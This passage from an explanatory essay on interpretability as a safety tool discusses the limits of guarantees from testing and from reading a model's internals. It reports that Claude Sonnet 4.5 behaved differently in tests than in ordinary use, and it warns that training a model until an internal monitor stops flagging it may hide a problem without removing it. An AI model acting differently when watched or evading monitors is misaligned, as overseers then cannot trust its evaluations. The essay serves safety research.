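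The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, which was not true of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A little knowledge of that model's internal activity showed that the apparent bound was wrong. Interpretability can thus make a bound from testing more trustworthy without explaining the whole model.

Stronger guarantees are much harder to get. Amodei hoped that interpretability would help set limits on a model's possible errors. Nanda said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. A simpler model might still give reliable predictions, but only about some aspects of the agent's behaviour.

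*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* recommends combining internal and external checks, since neither is highly reliable alone. If each of two checks misses 10% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, together they miss only 1%. Training could undermine that independence. If developers train a model until an internal monitor stops flagging it, the training may hide the signs of a problem instead of removing the problem.
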